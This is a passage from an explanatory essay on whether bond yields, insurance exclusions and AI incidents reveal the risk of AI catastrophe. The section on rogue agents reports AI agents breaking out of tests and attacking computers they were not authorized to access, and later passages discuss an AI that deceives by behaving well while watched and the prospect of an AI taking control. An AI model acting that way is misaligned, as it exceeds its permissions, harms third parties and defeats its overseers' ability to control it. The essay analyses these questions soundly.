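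One person spending her savings on a holiday won't affect interest rates. Rates would rise from reduced saving only if a very large number of ordinary savers were alarmed. Most of them are not professional traders, and nobody pays them to study AI. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* observed that no market analyst will earn anything by finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can decide whether to spend his savings.

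In Yudkowsky's terms, interest rates could be badly wrong about extinction without being exploitable. The share traders he trusts learn within months whether they were right, and they can keep what they win. Bond traders pricing in the risk of human extinction have neither advantage, although the same firms trade both shares and bonds.

The objection applies less to predictions of prosperity. If AI makes the economy grow quickly and money still matters afterwards, investors who foresaw it can profit, as people who bought shares in chipmakers early already have. But those share prices don't reveal much about the danger. Investors would pay a lot for a chipmaker that had a good chance of enormous profits and a smaller chance of helping to end the world, because if the world ended they would lose everything whatever they owned.

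### What bond prices did when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied whether news about AI moves interest rates. In the July 2026 version, they listed 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and measured how yields on American government bonds changed around those dates. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until the government repays it.

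If investors were beginning to expect either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Other things also move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The falls within 15 trading days of a release were larger than chance would easily explain, even after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 trading days either side, the results didn't pass the stricter test that included this adjustment.

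They also sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The volunteers' typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier near 17 of the release dates. Yields fell clearly only around those releases, so investors seem to have been reacting to AI progress, though it's much harder to say what they believed.

In the first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or thought an existential disaster had become less likely, or both. In the later version, they estimate that beliefs about extreme outcomes alone could explain the falls only if each release lowered the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. An extreme outcome here is either an existential disaster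 or so much abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd for investors to see AI improving faster than expected and conclude that both were becoming less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi found another reason to doubt that explanation. If investors revise only their estimate of the chance that money will become worthless, the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that pay out on the same day should change by the same proportion. But the ratio between their prices moved, at least for longer maturities.

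Other economists have suggested less dramatic causes. AI may make shareholders richer, and rich people save a large part of any gain, so they buy more bonds. Or people who own few shares may fear for their jobs and want safe savings. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports another puzzling result, that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control but rose when they released models anyone could download.

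So the market contains information about AI, but an outsider can't read a probability of catastrophe from it. The same fall in yields could mean that investors expect slower growth, or that they expect faster growth with most of the gains going to the rich. She would need to know which is true before she could learn anything about the danger from it.

### Insurance

Insurers seem better placed than bond traders, because they make money by pricing bad events and most of their contracts last about a year. Late in 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude losses caused by AI from ordinary business policies. From January 2026, insurers could also use standard wording that excludes generative AI.

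An insurer may refuse to cover a risk it considers unlikely because the losses would all come at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will very rarely get more than 130. If all the companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million in both cases, but an insurer with $1 billion in reserves can sell the first kind of policy and should not sell the second.

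Insurers' AI exclusions are some evidence that they can't yet rule out large, connected losses from AI. The exclusions are hardly evidence about extinction, because an insurer needs no reserves for a disaster that leaves no one to make a claim, and so has no reason to estimate how likely one is.

### What the rogue agents confirm

An outsider might learn more from what AI systems do than from what people will pay. In 2026, some AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked computers they were not authorized to access, as in the Hugging Face case. Some people had warned of something like this for years, while others had called it science fiction.

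The incidents confirm that an agent can take harmful steps that its developers neither asked for nor wanted, because those steps help with some task. They also confirm that large numbers of agents can cooperate in taking such steps, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. They don't show that any system wanted power for its own sake or would have resisted being switched off. According to the investigators, the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand and beat a test.

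How much these incidents should worry someone depends on what she believed before. In Field's survey, some researchers saw AI as a tool that people could always turn off. Suppose, for illustration, that such incidents were 90% likely by now if catastrophe is coming and 10% likely if AI is only a tool. They would then favour the pessimists' view over the tool view by 9 to 1. But many optimists also expected agents to misbehave, and thought developers would correct them as they went along. If such an optimist had put the chance of incidents at 80%, they would favour the pessimists' view over hers by only 1.1 to 1. The same events can therefore be strong evidence against one kind of scepticism and weak evidence against another.

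Optimists can add that people discovered the attack, stopped it and studied it, which is how engineers have made other machines safer. Pessimists reply that this works only on systems too weak to prevent it. In their view, the first AI able to take control will leave no second chance. Neither side can test this on today's systems. Developers get plenty of feedback from failures they survive, but pessimists doubt that those lessons will apply to an AI that can take control.

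Anyone who says the incidents raised her estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe should also be able to say what would have lowered it. Suppose she started the year at 20%, gave serious incidents a 50% chance, and would go up to 30% if they occurred. Then she should have been ready to drop to 10% if they didn't, because the average of the two has to equal 20%. If she would have stayed at 20% after a year without incidents, because a dangerous AI might be waiting to act, she should not have gone up to 30% when they occurred.

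### Whether claims of doom can be falsified

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) accuses the pessimists of avoiding tests altogether. Barnett, who also checked Yudkowsky's claims about Japan, works with his co-authors at Mechanize, an AI company. They say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard case for doom. They write that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence that everyone will die, but they don't think it is.

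Barnett has also charged, more specifically, that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute rarely predict anything new about what will happen *before* the disaster. If so, they can say they were right when AI systems behave badly, and when the systems behave well, they can say it is too early to tell.

One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that Yudkowsky had long ago objected to critics who accept only one kind of evidence. The objection has some merit, since people do accept arguments about events they have never seen. Reactor engineers do this with meltdowns, but they have thousands of tests of reactor parts. The argument for expecting an AI catastrophe depends on how a mind unlike any so far would behave, and its defenders have nowhere near as many tests of its separate steps.

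Another reply is that the pessimists have made risky predictions, but against different opponents. Twenty years ago, many people thought that general AI was impossible in their lifetimes, or that it would consist of separate tools that couldn't act on their own. Those predictions have fared badly. The pessimists struggle to make a distinguishing prediction only against opponents who also expected capable agents but disagree about whether those agents will cause a catastrophe. Both sides predict the same things until that outcome, so any difficulty in testing the pessimists' claim against the optimists' applies equally to the optimists' claim.

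The likelihood ratio partly supports this reply. If two people give the same probability to everything that will happen in the next ten years, nothing in those years will be evidence for one view over the other. If one starts with a 95% probability of catastrophe and the other with 5%, they will end the decade with the same probabilities, and the optimist will have been no more scientific than the pessimist.

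But the reply works only if the pessimist commits herself to the same predictions. Suppose she says instead that an AI which lies in tests is dangerous and that one which tells the truth is hiding how dangerous it is. She could be right, since a clever enough deceiver would behave well while people were watching. But then the AI's behaviour in tests is no evidence either way, and she can't present the next lie as confirmation. Likewise, the optimist isn't testing his view if he treats every well-behaved model as proof that safety methods work and every rogue agent as a fault that developers will soon fix.

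A claim that nobody can test may still be true. The mountain above the second valley may be about to collapse even if no one there can measure the danger. Barnett and colleagues would be wrong to infer from the lack of tests that the risk is small, and it would be just as wrong to use the lack of tests to shield a 95% estimate from criticism. Someone that confident needs reasons strong enough to justify her estimate before the outcome is known, and she should expect careful people who have read the same reasons to reach different estimates.

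Some predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested because they have dates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%. If people are still alive in the autumn of 2029, that will favour a 1% estimate over his by 0.99 to 0.30, or 3.3 to 1. An outsider who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should then give his a 23% chance of being the better one. Extinction would favour his estimate by 70 to 1, but no one could use that result. His estimate also assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so the test won't count if governments act before that date.
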